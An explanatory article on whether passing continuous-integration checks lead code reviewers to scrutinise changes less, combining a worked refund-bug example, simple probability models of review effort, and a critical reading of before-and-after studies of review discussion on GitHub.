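# How passing continuous integration checks change code reviewers' scrutiny

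## What automated checks and human reviewers each do

In code review, a developer reads a proposed change that someone else wrote before it joins the project's shared code. According to *The End of Code Review* (2026), the practice descends from the formal inspection, a staged procedure that Michael Fagan described at IBM in 1976 and that could take up to three percent of a project's total effort. Most teams now use a lighter process. In *Expectations, Outcomes, and Challenges Of Modern Code Review*, a study of Microsoft's developers, Bacchelli and Bird define modern code review as informal, regular and tool-based.

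Continuous integration (CI) automatically builds and tests each proposed change, usually before a human reviews it. *The Effects of Continuous Integration on Software Development* (Soares, Sizilio and colleagues, 2021) traces CI to Extreme Programming, a method Kent Beck proposed in the late 1990s. Developers were meant to combine their work every few hours to avoid a large, difficult merge after weeks of working separately. The rules that developed around CI include automating the build, making every test and inspection pass, and keeping builds under ten minutes, because a team that waits longer may give up on the practice.

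A project adopts CI once, but each change after that has its own build outcome: passed, failed, errored or cancelled. Plenty of changes still fail in projects that use CI, so a project's use of CI doesn't show that a particular change passed.

### How a change travels

Suppose a developer at an online shop writes a refund function that takes an order and an amount. If the amount equals the order's total, the function pays out the total. Otherwise it should pay out the amount, but the developer has mistakenly written the total minus the amount, so a customer who returns a $30 shirt from an $80 order gets $50. The developer has also written two tests, both of which request a full refund.

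The author puts this code on a branch, a line of work separate from the main code, and opens a pull request (GitLab calls it a merge request). The pull request page shows a description of the change and the lines that differ. Opening it triggers the CI service, which builds the program and runs the checks the project has configured. GitHub's *Continuous integration* mentions linters (which check style and formatting), security checks, functional tests and code coverage (how much of the code the tests execute). Many projects add static analysis, which looks for suspicious patterns in the code without running it. Each result appears on the pull request near the merge button, as a green tick or a red cross. The refund function builds and passes the formatting check, static analysis and both tests, so the author sees only green ticks.

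After CI runs, a reviewer reads the change, can comment on single lines, and finishes by leaving a general comment, approving the change, or requesting changes. GitHub's *Pull request reviews* describes a request for changes as feedback the author should address before merging. The author replies with new commits, CI runs again, and the process repeats until somebody merges or closes the pull request. Other tools follow much the same order. On Gerrit, which the OpenStack community uses, bots run static analysis and tests before a person reviews the change, as *Understanding Code Smell Detection via Code Review* (2021) describes.

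Projects partly choose for themselves whether automated checks or human review comes first. Davila and Nunes (2021), in *A Systematic Literature Review and Taxonomy of Modern Code Review*, found no strict guidelines for adopting modern review, and each project sets its own policy. GitHub also leaves the order open, describing changes that pass all the tests in a workflow as "ready to be reviewed by a team member or merged".

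### Required checks and required approvals

Anyone with the right permissions can merge a change despite a failed check or a missing review, unless the project requires passing checks or reviews. On GitHub, an administrator sets these requirements by protecting a branch, usually the main one. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, a required status check blocks merging until a named check has a successful, skipped or neutral result. A required review blocks merging until a set number of people with write access to the repository have approved.

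Required checks and required reviews look alike on the pull request page, but a program completes the checks by applying prewritten rules in the same way to every change. A review requires a person to make a decision, and GitHub cannot detect what that decision was based on, so an approval counts the same whether the reviewer spent an hour reading the change or didn't read it at all.

A check result belongs to a particular commit, so new code needs a new run, but an approval can remain valid after the code changes. Unless the project dismisses stale approvals, the refund author could get an approval, push another commit, and merge once the checks pass again, even though the reviewer never approved that last commit. By default, administrators can bypass both the check and approval requirements.

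### What a green tick leaves open

A green tick usually means that the checks the project configured ran and reported no failure. But according to GitHub's *Status checks*, a job that a workflow skips also reports "Success" and does not block the merge, even if the project requires that job. If the shop runs its payment tests only when a file in the payments folder changes, and the author has put the refund function in another folder, the payment tests never run and the tick is still green. GitHub's *Troubleshooting required status checks* explains that if the project puts that condition on the whole workflow instead of the single job, no result arrives and the pull request stays blocked with the message "Waiting for status to be reported". Anyone with write permission can also set the state of a check by hand, though a project can insist that a required check come from a particular app.

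Even if every check runs, the tests miss the bug in the refund function. Both tests request a full refund, so the program takes the first branch and returns the right amount without executing the line with the faulty subtraction. A coverage check might catch this if the project's threshold were high enough for one unexecuted line to fail it.

A test for partial refunds may not catch the bug. If the author tests a $40 refund on an $80 order, the test passes because 80 minus 40 is 40. Or the author might run the function with $30, see $50, and paste 50 into the test as the expected answer. Either way, every line has a passing test, but customers still get the wrong refunds. In the second case, the test will also fail when someone corrects the subtraction.

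Even if the repaired function's arithmetic is correct, the function may not do what the shop wants. For example, the shop's policy may be to give store credit for partial returns. An author's tests check the code against what the author believed it should do, so they can pass even when that belief is wrong.

Checks can also miss problems that arise while a pull request waits for review. GitHub lets a project choose whether a branch must be up to date with the main code before it merges (a strict check) or not (a loose one). Under the loose setting, a colleague might merge a change that switches order totals from dollars to cents while the refund change waits for review. Both pull requests pass their checks, but the combined code is broken.

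Developers do encounter incorrect changes that pass automated checks. For *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at one large software company. Interviewees described subtly incorrect pull requests that can show signs of correctness, such as passing tests and builds, and that only someone who knows the domain would recognise as harmful. One recalled a change that fixed the reported problem but introduced a fault in how nearly everyone views their mail, which the team noticed after the code had been merged. In *Unveiling the Relationship Between Continuous Integration and Code Review*, Silva, Silva and colleagues held focus groups with teams from ten closed-source projects. Participants linked bad CI practices, including poor testing strategies, to delays, overloaded reviewers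 and undetected problems. Both studies report recollections and opinions, so they show that bad changes can pass the checks but give little evidence of how often this happens.

Passing the automated checks still lowers the odds that a change is faulty, by an amount that depends on the tests.

### What the human review is for

Developers rank finding defects, such as the refund error, as their main reason for reviewing code. When Bacchelli and Bird asked 873 programmers at Microsoft to rank their reasons, 44% put finding defects first and 39% put code improvement first, which includes making code more readable and consistent and removing dead code. Finding better solutions, sharing knowledge, keeping the team aware of changes and sharing ownership of the code ranked lower, though interviewees repeatedly brought up knowledge transfer unprompted.

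The same study sorted 570 review comments by hand and found that 29% proposed code improvements and 14% concerned defects. Of the 78 defect comments, 65 dealt with small logical slips, such as a wrong expression in an "if" clause, and only six with high-level problems. The refund error is also a small logical slip. A separate Microsoft study by Czerwonka and colleagues, cited in *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026), found that 15% of comments pointed to possible defects. *The End of Code Review*, a position paper arguing that coding agents supersede human inspection, cites Czerwonka's work to conclude more bluntly that reviews "do not find bugs" of the deep, logical sort, and that their main value lies in knowledge transfer and maintainability.

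That claim is stronger than the percentages support. They are shares of comments, not of bugs caught, and one comment about partial refunds may matter more to the shop than ten about variable names. Bacchelli and Bird also sampled only threads with at least two comments, which excludes any lone comment that the author acted on without replying. The figures do support the view that much of what reviewers contribute is something other than finding defects, and that a test suite can't provide most of those other contributions.

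In the shop's case, a reviewer might raise design questions, such as whether refunds belong in this part of the program or whether a function that moves money should also record who asked for it. They might find the code correct but too tangled for the next person to change safely. Reading it also teaches them how refunds work, so someone else knows when the author is on holiday. *Code Review as Decision-Making* (2025) adds two benefits to the usual list, keeping track of the reasons for a change and avoiding build breaks, though CI has since largely taken over the second.

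Reviewers need to read the tests as well. The tests arrive in the same pull request as the code, and CI runs them without checking whether they test the right thing. In this example, a reviewer could find the bug most easily by asking why both tests refund the whole order. A reviewer who sees the tick and skips the test file misses the best chance to learn how much the passing result means.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 71% of those who answered the item agreed that their reviewing had shifted toward higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. The survey also found that 56% spent more effort verifying that a change addresses the right problem. The question was about the effect of AI-assisted programming, though, so the answers do not isolate the effect of CI.

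### Scrutiny and discussion

Scrutiny is the effort a reviewer puts into finding out whether a change is right. Review discussion consists of the comments people write on the pull request. A repository records the discussion, the decision and the time of the decision, but not the reviewer's reading of the change.

Suppose the author had written the subtraction correctly. One reviewer works through the function with an $80 order and a $30 return, opens the test file, checks the shop's policy, finds nothing wrong and approves. Another sees that the checks passed and approves at once. The second reviewer may be showing automation bias, the tendency to let an automated system's output replace one's own checking, but both reviews leave the same record, an approval with no comments.

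A review with many comments can also miss serious problems. A senior developer told Bacchelli and Bird of reviews in which somebody had commented "on formatting while missing the fact that there were security issues". Reviewers could likewise leave five comments on the refund function's variable names and miss that it overpays the customer by $20. Written comments also leave out some careful reviewing, since developers in that study talked to the author in person for somewhere between 20% and 40% of reviews.

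Earlier studies summarised in *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found no comments on 64.7% of pull requests and only "looks good to me" on 18%. The paper cites these figures as evidence of rubber-stamping, or approval without scrutiny. Some of those approvals surely were rubber-stamped, but others must have followed a proper reading of a small, sound change, and the counts don't show the proportion of each.

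Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, ran into the same difficulty with 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Between the first tenth of their reviews and the last, line-by-line comments fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review while approvals rose. The researchers thought the most likely explanation was that reviewers were putting less effort into inspection. They acknowledged that they had no direct measure of the code's quality, so the agents may simply have improved and left less to comment on. In the same data, the median wait between the opening of a pull request and its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but this is no better a measure of scrutiny because it includes the time the request sat in a queue before anyone looked at it.

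Once a linter in CI handles formatting, reviewers stop commenting on it, so the discussion shrinks even if they read just as closely as before. Fewer comments could mean that reviewers have reallocated the saved effort to design and tests, or just as easily that they stopped reading once they saw that the checks had passed. Planting the partial-refund bug in a change and counting how many reviewers report it would come much closer to measuring scrutiny.

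## How much less a reviewer should check after a pass

A passing check lowers the chance that a change is faulty, so reviewers may be right to read it less closely. Judging whether they cut back too far requires an estimate of how much less they should check.

### The chance of a defect after a pass

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the chance that a change is defective once it has passed. For illustration, suppose 20 of every 100 changes are defective, the tests catch 60% of the defective ones, and sound changes always pass. The tests stop 12 defective changes and let through the other 8, along with all 80 sound ones. Of the 88 changes that pass, 8 are defective, so a pass lowers the chance of a defect from 20% to about 9%.

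If the author ran the tests beforehand, saw failures, and kept editing until they passed, as AI coding agents often do, the remaining defects are mostly ones the tests don't detect. If 20 in 100 of these edited changes are still defective and the tests catch only 10% of the defective ones, 98 changes pass and 18 of those are defective. A pass therefore lowers the chance of a defect only from 20% to about 18%.

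The second result assumes that the editing left as many defective changes as before. If the author had repaired the 12 changes that the tests stopped in the first example, only 8 in 100 would still be defective, and the reviewer could relax as much as in that example. How much the reviewer can relax therefore depends on whether the edits removed the fault or only the test failure, and the pull request page looks the same in both cases.

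How much a pass lowers the chance of a defect depends mostly on the share of defective changes that the tests catch, and much less on false alarms. If unreliable tests fail 5% of the sound changes in the first example, 76 sound changes pass instead of 80, and the chance of a defect after a pass rises from 9.1% to 9.5%.

### How many minutes a pass saves

A simple model turns these probabilities into review time. A review of e minutes finds a defect, if there is one, with probability 1 − exp(−e/τ), where a larger τ means a slower reviewer. With τ at 20 minutes (also an assumption), a reviewer finds 63% of defects in 20 minutes, 86% in 40 and 95% in an hour, so each extra minute finds fewer defects than the one before. Engineers use the same curve elsewhere. *A probabilistic early fault detection model for a feedback machining system* applies it to finding faults in repaired machines, and *The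 optimum speed of visual inspection using a random search strategy* uses a random-search model to find the working speed that best balances the cost of an inspector's time against the cost of errors. Pollock (1964), in *Sequential Search and Detection*, worked out least-cost strategies for a searcher who, like a code reviewer, knows only the probability that the target is there.

Let p be the chance of a defect, L the loss if the reviewer misses it, and c the cost of a minute of review. The expected cost of a review is

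p·L·exp(−e/τ) + c·e

The first part shrinks as the reviewer spends longer and the second part grows. The reviewer should stop when one more minute costs as much as it saves, which happens at

e = τ·ln(pL/(cτ))

If pL is smaller than cτ, the logarithm is negative and the best review time is zero.

When p falls, the best review time falls by τ times the logarithm of the old p divided by the new p. This reduction doesn't depend on the loss or the cost per minute, provided a review is still worth doing. A fall from 20% to 9% therefore justifies about 16 fewer minutes, whether the change affects payments or a settings menu. A fall from 20% to 18% justifies about 2 fewer.

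The total time does depend on the stakes. The table assumes that a missed defect costs $2,000 and a minute of review costs $2.

| What the reviewer knows | Chance of a defect | Best review time | Share of defects the reviewer misses | Defective changes approved per 100 reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test result | 20% | 46 minutes | 10% | 2 |
| Pass, and the tests catch 60% | 9% | 30 minutes | 22% | 2 |
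| Pass, and the tests catch 10% | 18% | 44 minutes | 11% | 2 |

A reviewer who cuts back by the right amount after a pass misses a larger share of defects, 22% instead of 10%, but approves no more defective changes because there are fewer defects to miss. So if reviewers in an experiment overlooked more planted bugs after seeing a green tick, that alone wouldn't prove that they trust the tick too much.

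Reviewing less after a pass does harm when the reviewer misjudges the tests. Suppose an author edits a change until the tests pass, and the reviewer spends 30 minutes on it as if the tests had caught 60% of defects. Reviewers who do this approve about 4 defective changes per 100 instead of 2. If a missed defect would cost only $300, the model gives 8 minutes of review without a test result and none after a pass from the stronger tests.

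People seem to set their effort roughly this way when they search. A review of visual search research, *Seeing Beyond Salience and Guidance*, describes the decision to stop as weighing the time saved against the risk of missing the target, and says it depends largely on how likely people think the target is. Drury and Chi (1995), in *A test of economic models of stopping policy in visual search*, had ten students inspect printed circuit boards to test a model of this trade-off. *Limits to human optimization in inspection performance* found some aspects of optimal behaviour in ten people doing a task that combined searching with deciding. Both experiments were tiny and involved looking at objects. Reading code is different, because a reviewer who has misunderstood a function may read it five more times without getting any closer to the bug.

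### Which defects are left

In the model, all defects are alike, but the defects left after a pass are the ones the tests can't detect. Suppose 12 of the 20 defective changes have faults the tests always catch, such as a crash on an ordinary order, and 8 have faults the tests never catch, such as a wrong rule for partial refunds. After a pass, the chance of the first kind is zero. The chance of the second kind rises slightly, from 8 in 100 to 8 in 88, because the 12 changes that failed are no longer in the pool.

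If the reviewer could search for each kind of bug separately, they should stop looking for crashes and spend 2 or 3 minutes more on the refund rules. In practice, one careful reading may find both kinds, so the saving is smaller and harder to see. But a reviewer who does less of everything after a pass also checks the refund rules less, which is a mistake. It is more useful to check what the tests don't exercise, whether their expected answers are right, and whether the change does what the shop wants.

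The model also counts only defects. A pass doesn't weaken the other reasons for review, such as judging the design or learning the code.

### Whether a visible signal tracks quality

A reviewer can use this only if they know roughly what share of bugs the tests catch, and a green tick looks the same whether that share is 60% or 10%. They could estimate it by reading the tests or from outward signs of how carefully people run the project.

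One such sign is a repository badge, a small image on a project's front page that shows, for instance, whether the latest build passed or how much of the code the tests cover. In *Adding Sparkle to Social Coding*, Trockman, Zhou and colleagues (2018) studied whether badges track quality on npm, a large registry of JavaScript packages. Because a badge describes a whole project, their results can help a reviewer judge how good its tests are likely to be, but not whether a particular change is correct.

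The study began with a survey of 32 package maintainers and 57 contributors, about 15% of the people contacted. Among maintainers, 88% agreed that badges in general indicate a project's quality, but only 53% of contributors did. Most contributors (61%) said badges don't affect their decision to contribute, though some expected an unconscious influence.

The team then mined 294,941 packages, 46% of which had at least one badge. Among packages with a quality-assurance badge (build status, test coverage or static analysis), 93.5% had tests, while the researchers could detect no test code in 39% of packages overall. After they controlled for things any visitor can see, such as a project's stars, the odds of having tests were 18 times higher with such a badge. The badge was much less informative about how extensive the tests were. Among packages with tests, those with a badge had test suites about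 18% larger, and adding badges to the statistical model raised the variation it explained only from 78.2% to 78.4%.

Among 3,344 packages with more than 50 pull requests each, pull requests were also 24% more likely to include tests if the package had a quality-assurance badge other than a coverage badge. The team also followed 324 packages for nine months before and after they added a coverage badge. The monthly share of pull requests with tests jumped by 23% on average when the badge appeared, then slowly declined. In a larger sample, test suites grew slightly when packages adopted the badge, but their growth rate barely changed afterwards.

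The researchers say their findings don't establish cause, and that they usually couldn't separate the badge from the practice behind it. Badges that only give information, such as the latest version number, also went with more up-to-date dependencies (the outside packages a project relies on). The researchers speculate that maintainers add badges while cleaning up other things, which may explain part of the association.

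Two limits matter more for a reviewer. The study measured test suites by their size in bytes, which is a poor proxy for the share of defects they catch. It also counted badges reading "failing" the same as badges reading "passing". The results support treating a build badge as good evidence that a project has tests, but as weak evidence of how much a reviewer can rely on a pass.

Trockman and colleagues also draw on signalling theory, the study of how people judge qualities they can't observe directly. According to the research they cite, people tend to prefer a signal that is easy to read over a more reliable one that takes work to assess. A reviewer with that preference would look at the tick and not open the test file. The team also warns that displaying coverage could lead people to write tests only to raise the percentage, which would make the easy signal even less reliable.

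### Four explanations for fewer comments

If reviewers write fewer comments after a project adopts automated checks, they may be rightly saving effort, moving it to other matters, or trusting the checks too much. Or the reviewers may not have changed, and code authors may be fixing faults before review.

If reviewers are right to check less after a pass, their comments should decrease mainly on topics the checks cover, such as style and ordinary test failures, and comments on other topics shouldn't increase much. Reviewers may miss a larger share of the remaining defects, but the number of defective changes they approve per 100 should not go up. The reduction in checking should also be larger where the tests are stronger.

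Reallocation means reviewers spend the saved effort on what the checks can't evaluate. They should then comment more on design, the tests and the purpose of the change, and miss fewer of the kinds of defects that tests don't catch. The total number of comments could rise or fall, since one comment on where the refund function belongs may take as much thought as ten on its formatting.

Reviewers who over-trust a pass check less than the remaining risk warrants. They would probably comment less on every topic, including design and intent, and more defects would reach the main code, mostly of kinds the tests don't cover. Psychologists call reduced monitoring of a trusted system automation complacency, and missing a problem because the system didn't flag it an omission error. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of experiments on people working with automated systems,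 found that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. If that carries over to code review, scrutiny should drop most among reviewers with long queues or pressing work of their own.

Review comments can fall sharply without any change in how reviewers work, because authors fix defects before review. Soares and colleagues describe CI practice as asking developers to run a private build on their own machine before they submit a change, and to fix a broken build before doing anything else. If 20 of 100 changes each contain a defect, and reviewers find 90% of the defects and write one comment on each, they write 18 comments. If authors repair 12 of those changes before review, reviewers working just as hard write about 7. In this case, comments on topics outside the checks shouldn't change, and fewer defects should reach the main code. The share of defects that reviewers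 miss could still rise, because those left for them are harder to find.

### Data that would tell them apart

All four explanations are consistent with fewer comments, so counting comments can't show which is right. Sorting the comments by topic helps if researchers compare the number on each topic per pull request rather than percentages. If reviewers used to write six comments on formatting and four on design, and a linter removes the need for the six, design goes from 40% of the comments to 100% even though reviewers are giving it no more thought. Reallocation would require the number of design comments to rise, such as from four to five or six.

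To detect authors' repairs, researchers can look at how often CI failed before the first review and what the commits after each failure changed. This will miss faults that authors fixed after building on their own machines, because those builds leave no record on the pull request. A direct test would give reviewers identical code with and without the check results, so that authors' repairs couldn't explain any difference in scrutiny.

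Justified saving of effort and over-trust are the hardest to tell apart, because reviewers do less in both cases. Researchers who study flight simulation have had a similar problem, since they can't call a pilot complacent without a standard for how much checking is enough. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* sets a standard by calculating how often operators should look at an automated task while doing others. Unlike in the review model above, the best strategy doesn't depend on how reliable the automation is. When the researchers applied their model to earlier data, they found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than the optimum. But these people became more efficient over time, which the researchers took as evidence against complacency as the explanation for their poor monitoring.

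An experiment on code review could show all reviewers the same green tick but vary the tests behind it. One group would get tests that catch about 60% of defective changes, the other tests that catch about 10%, and both could open the test files. Under the assumptions in the table, well-calibrated reviewers would spend about 14 minutes longer with the weaker tests. If both groups spent the same short time, they would be responding to the tick alone.

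In real projects, researchers could estimate how much the tests catch by planting small faults in the code and counting how many make a test fail, a technique called mutation testing. They could then see whether reviewers reduce their checking less after a pass where the tests are weaker. They could also trace bugs found later to the changes that introduced them, which would give a minimum count of the defects reviewers missed, since some will not have been found yet.

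## Before-and-after studies of discussion when projects adopt automated checks

Researchers have used the comments stored in project repositories to test whether people discuss pull requests less after a project adopts CI. Comment counts can show how much discussion changes and in which direction, but they can't show whether a drop reflects a justified saving of effort or over-trust in the checks. The studies disagree about the direction of the change, and most of the effect sizes they report are small.

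### The regression discontinuity design

Comparing average comment counts before and after adoption is misleading if discussion was already changing. Suppose pull requests at the online shop get 6 comments each in the first month on record, and the number falls by 0.1 every month as team members get used to each other's code. The shop adopts CI after a year, and the decline continues at the same rate. Pull requests average 5.45 comments in the year before adoption and 4.25 in the year after, so CI seems to have removed 1.2 comments per pull request although it had no effect.

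A regression discontinuity design deals with this by estimating the trend before adoption and measuring departures from it. Researchers also call it an interrupted time series when the cut-off is a date. According to Wessel, Serebrenik and colleagues (2021), in *Quality Gatekeepers*, it was Zhao, Serebrenik and colleagues who brought the design into research on software development, with a study of projects that adopted Travis CI. The usual model is

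comments = α + β·time + γ·intervention + δ·time after intervention + η·controls + ε

"Time" is the number of months since the records began. "Intervention" is 0 before adoption and 1 after it. "Time after intervention" is 0 until adoption and then the number of months since adoption. α is the starting level, and ε is the variation the model doesn't account for.

β is the trend before adoption, γ is the jump at adoption, and δ is the change in slope afterwards, so the new slope is β + δ. After m months, the project's comments differ from its old trend by γ + δ·m. In the shop's case, β is −0.1, and both γ and δ are zero. If a linter had removed two formatting comments per pull request overnight, γ would be −2. If reviewers had gradually come to rely on the checks, δ would be negative.

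Researchers usually pool hundreds of projects, align them by adoption date and give each project its own baseline. They control for factors such as the number of contributors and the number of pull requests opened that month. They often exclude the 30 days around adoption, when teams are still setting up the tool.

The method assumes that the old trend would have continued if the project hadn't adopted CI, which requires that nothing else affecting comments changes at the same time. This is hard to guarantee because projects choose when to adopt CI. A new maintainer might set up CI, write a guide for contributors and ask for smaller pull requests in the same week, and the estimated effect of CI would then include the effects of the other two changes. Pooling many projects averages out one-off events, such as a rush before a release, but not changes that typically accompany CI adoption.

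### Less discussion after Travis CI

*The silent helper* (Cassee, Vasilescu and Serebrenik, 2020) is the most direct study of CI and review discussion. It examined 685 GitHub projects that had adopted Travis CI, the platform's most popular CI service at the time, to test the expectation that CI lets reviewers concentrate on harder questions that automated checks can't settle.

One before-and-after study measured general comments on pull requests as a whole, review comments on particular lines of code, and the number of commits authors added after opening a pull request. Discussion decreased after projects adopted automated checks, but the trend in these later commits did not change.

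Authors kept pushing commits to their pull requests as often as before, so fewer revisions don't explain the drop in discussion. Cassee and colleagues concluded that developers do the same amount of work while communicating less, and they call CI a "silent helper". Suppose a refund function crashes on an empty order. Without CI, a reviewer runs the tests and comments on the crash, and the author pushes a fix. With CI, the author sees the failed check and pushes the same fix without anyone having to comment.

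This is a reasonable interpretation, since the number of later commits would have dropped if authors had simply moved all their repairs to before they opened the pull request. But the number of commits can stay the same while what they fix changes. Suppose reviewers at the shop used to prompt three commits on a typical pull request, one for formatting, one for a failing test and one for a missing refund rule. After adoption, the linter prompts two commits and the test suite one, and nobody asks about the refund rule any more. The author still pushes three commits and reviewers leave fewer comments, but the review has become worse.

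The result also counts against the hope that reviewers would replace their comments on easy matters with as many comments on difficult ones. They may still have shifted some of their attention to difficult matters while writing fewer comments in total.

### Coverage bots

In addition to a tick, some projects use a bot that comments on each pull request. Codecov, for example, reports how the change affects code coverage once all the tests have passed. Wessel and colleagues studied 1,194 GitHub projects that adopted such a bot, of which 730 used Coveralls, 460 used Codecov and four used similar bots.

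The study started with 4,767 projects and excluded those with too little activity, those that used several bots, and 272 where the bot had posted nothing in the last four months. Its results therefore describe projects that kept the bot, and probably leave out teams that switched it off because they found it made reviews worse.

A pilot study of two projects had suggested that comments would increase. They rose in CakePHP, a web framework, but didn't change significantly in the Julia programming language project. In the full sample, the outcome was the monthly median number of human comments on a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient of 0.023 means a change of roughly 2.3%.

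On merged pull requests, comments rose by 2.3% at adoption and then fell by about 0.2% a month relative to the old trend. The researchers summarise this as less communication, but they followed the projects for only a year, and the decline would need about that long to cancel the initial rise (9 to 16 months, allowing for rounding of the coefficients). For most of that year, their model implies slightly more discussion of merged pull requests than the old trend would have produced. On rejected pull requests, comments fell by 2.5% at adoption and the monthly trend didn't change.

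These effects are tiny. For a project whose median pull request gets four comments, a 2.3% change is less than a tenth of a comment. In the model for merged pull requests, how long a pull request stayed open explained about 4,000 times as much of the variation as the jump at adoption.

The model also holds time to merge constant, even though the bot may change it. In the same study, time to merge rose by about 29% at adoption, and the number of commits on merged pull requests rose by about 15%. Pull requests that stay open longer tend to collect more comments, so the estimate leaves out any extra discussion caused by the bot delaying merges. Without this control, the estimated initial rise in comments would probably be larger.

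The effects on decisions were bigger. When projects adopted automated checks, merged pull requests per month rose by about 10% and rejected ones fell by about 15%, and both kept moving in the same direction relative to their old trends. This makes the comment results harder to interpret, because the merged group may now include pull requests that maintainers would once have rejected. Comments per merged pull request could change for that reason even if reviewers treated every change as they did before.

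### What the bot users thought

The researchers also interviewed 12 open-source developers who had used these bots. The interviewer told them that projects had more merges, fewer rejections and less communication after adoption, and asked them to guess why. Their answers are therefore hypotheses about the cause, not independent evidence that discussion fell.

Eight of the 12 participants thought that the bot had changed what people discuss. One recalled a maintainer who kept having to write that tests were missing, until the bot took over. This explanation for fewer comments is harmless, because the bot makes a routine request and saves the maintainer the effort. Five said that the bot pushes contributors to act, which would also reduce comments without changing how carefully reviewers read.

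Eight interviewees mentioned greater confidence in the process. One of them was reassured that "at least a test has been written for that line of code". In the refund example, a test that refunds $40 from an $80 order would satisfy this reviewer, even though the subtraction is wrong. Another interviewee thought people might communicate less because they "get a bit overdependent on bots" and trust them too much, and a third said that maintainers who trust the bot ask fewer questions. These remarks come closest to describing automation complacency, but they are a few people's guesses about developers in general.

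Two interviewees described the bots' repetitive comments as noise, and one said that developers pay less attention to them as a result. Contrary to the general pattern, one developer found that the bot led to longer discussions, because he had to ask the engineers what kind of test would satisfy it.

Eight interviewees said they had seen less communication in their own projects. That impression is stronger than the statistics justify, at least for merged pull requests in the first year. The interviewees had just heard the finding, which may have influenced what they remembered. They may also have noticed that comments asking for tests had disappeared but missed other comments that replaced them.

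### GitHub Actions gives the opposite signs

In November 2019, GitHub publicly released GitHub Actions, which runs automated workflows when something happens in a repository, such as somebody opening a pull request. In *GitHub Actions*, Wessel, Vargovich and colleagues found that 1,489 of the 5,000 most-starred repositories on GitHub used the service. They fitted the same kind of model to 662 active projects, using data from the year before and the year after each project adopted GitHub Actions.

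The table compares their comment results with those for the coverage bots. The last column shows the gap from the old trend after 12 months, which combines the jump and the change in slope.

| What the project adopted | Pull requests | Change in comments at adoption | Further change per month | Gap after 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage bot | Merged | +2.3% | −0.2% | About 0 |
| Coverage bot | Rejected | −2.5% | None detected | About −2.5% |
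| GitHub Actions | Merged | −2.3% | +0.6% | About +5% |
| GitHub Actions | Rejected | +3.5% | −1.8% | About −17% |

The two studies found opposite changes in comments on merged pull requests. Comments rose at first and then declined in projects that adopted a bot, but dipped and then grew in projects that adopted GitHub Actions, exceeding the pre-adoption trend after about four months. Neither pattern matches the overall fall in discussion that Cassee and colleagues found. Both studies found fewer comments on rejected pull requests a year after adoption, although the drop was much larger with GitHub Actions.

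The most likely reason for the disagreement is that adopting GitHub Actions often doesn't mean adopting CI. A project may use it only to greet newcomers, publish packages or deploy websites, which gives reviewers no test results. Other projects may have run CI on Travis for years before moving to GitHub Actions, so their reviewers saw passing checks both before and after the switch. The model does not control for earlier CI use.

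The researchers repeated the analysis for separate categories of Actions. In projects that used Actions from the "continuous integration" category, comments on merged pull requests didn't change significantly, either at adoption or afterwards. Comments on rejected ones fell by about 2.7% a month relative to the old trend. This looks like the fairest comparison with Cassee and colleagues, but the categories don't reliably show which projects run tests, because an Action's publisher chooses its category. A workflow that fetches the code, installs Node.js and runs the project's own test command may use only Actions from the "utilities" category, so the CI group could be missing many projects that run CI.

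How the studies treated bot comments and when projects adopted the tools may also matter. The bot study excluded comments by bots. The GitHub Actions study describes its measure as human conversation, but its definition doesn't mention excluding bots. Wessel and colleagues warn that an Action can post through an ordinary user's account, which makes its comments hard to tell from a person's. For projects that adopted GitHub Actions soon after its release, the year after adoption was 2020, when many people began working from home. A general change in how developers communicated that year would look like an effect of the tool.

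The researchers ran placebo tests, refitting the model with false adoption dates, and report that the results supported the model. These tests can show whether a model detects jumps regardless of the date, but they can't rule out that something else changed on the true date.

Summarizing the results of these studies as "more" or "fewer" can also mislead, because the immediate change at adoption and the later trend often go in different directions. The GitHub Actions study concludes that projects reject more pull requests after adoption. According to its coefficients, rejections were growing by about 1.2% a month before adoption, dropped by 4% at adoption, and then grew by only 0.5% a month. Rejections increased over time but stayed below the old trend. The study also concludes that merging takes longer, but by its coefficients, merge time fell by about 12% at adoption and exceeded the old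 trend only after six or seven months. Another passage in the study describes the trend after adoption as a decrease.

### Projects that never adopted CI

A control group is another way to check whether a change after adoption is related to the tool. *Studying the impact of CI on pull request delivery time* (Guo and Leitner, 2019) shows how much difference a control group can make. The study measured speed instead of comments, but a change in either may be unrelated to the tool.

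Guo and Leitner repeated Bernardo, da Costa and Kulesza's earlier study of whether 87 open-source projects delivered pull requests faster after adopting CI. They worried that projects might speed up or slow down with age, regardless of CI use, so they collected 54 further projects that had adopted Travis CI and 28 popular projects that, as far as they could tell, had never used any CI service.

Projects without CI have no adoption date, so Guo and Leitner gave each control project an artificial one at 38% of its lifetime, the average point at which the original projects had adopted CI. The table shows the share of projects in each group that became faster after the real or artificial date.

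| Stage | Original adopters (87) | New adopters (54) | Never adopted CI (28) |
|---|---|---|---|
| From merge to release | 48% | 58% | 59% |
| From opening to merge | 29% | 20% | 28% |
| From opening to release | 52% | 47% | 40% |

The projects without CI look much like the others. The time from opening to merge, which includes code review, fell in 28% of them after a date on which nothing in particular had happened, compared with 29% of the original adopters. The change in this time was statistically significant in 78% of the original adopters but also in 89% of the control projects, so the adopters' result is not strong evidence that CI matters.

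Projects in both groups of adopters merged more pull requests per release after adoption, and this was one effect that the control group didn't also show. Guo and Leitner conclude that CI has at most a modest effect on how fast a project handles each pull request, but that projects with CI handle more of them.

That result offers another explanation for fewer review comments. If the same few maintainers handle more pull requests, they have less time for each one and may comment less even if they ignore the passing checks. People also tend to monitor automation less closely when their workload is heavier, so CI could reduce scrutiny both by reassuring reviewers and by giving them more to review.

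The control group is small because few popular projects do without CI, and those that do may differ from the rest in their aims and habits. Some may run CI on a company's private servers, where outsiders can't see it. Guo and Leitner also applied only simple before-and-after tests to the control projects, but used regression discontinuity on the adopters. They found no general trend in merge times that could have misled the earlier study, though their linear and non-linear models explained at most 35% of the variation in any of the original projects.

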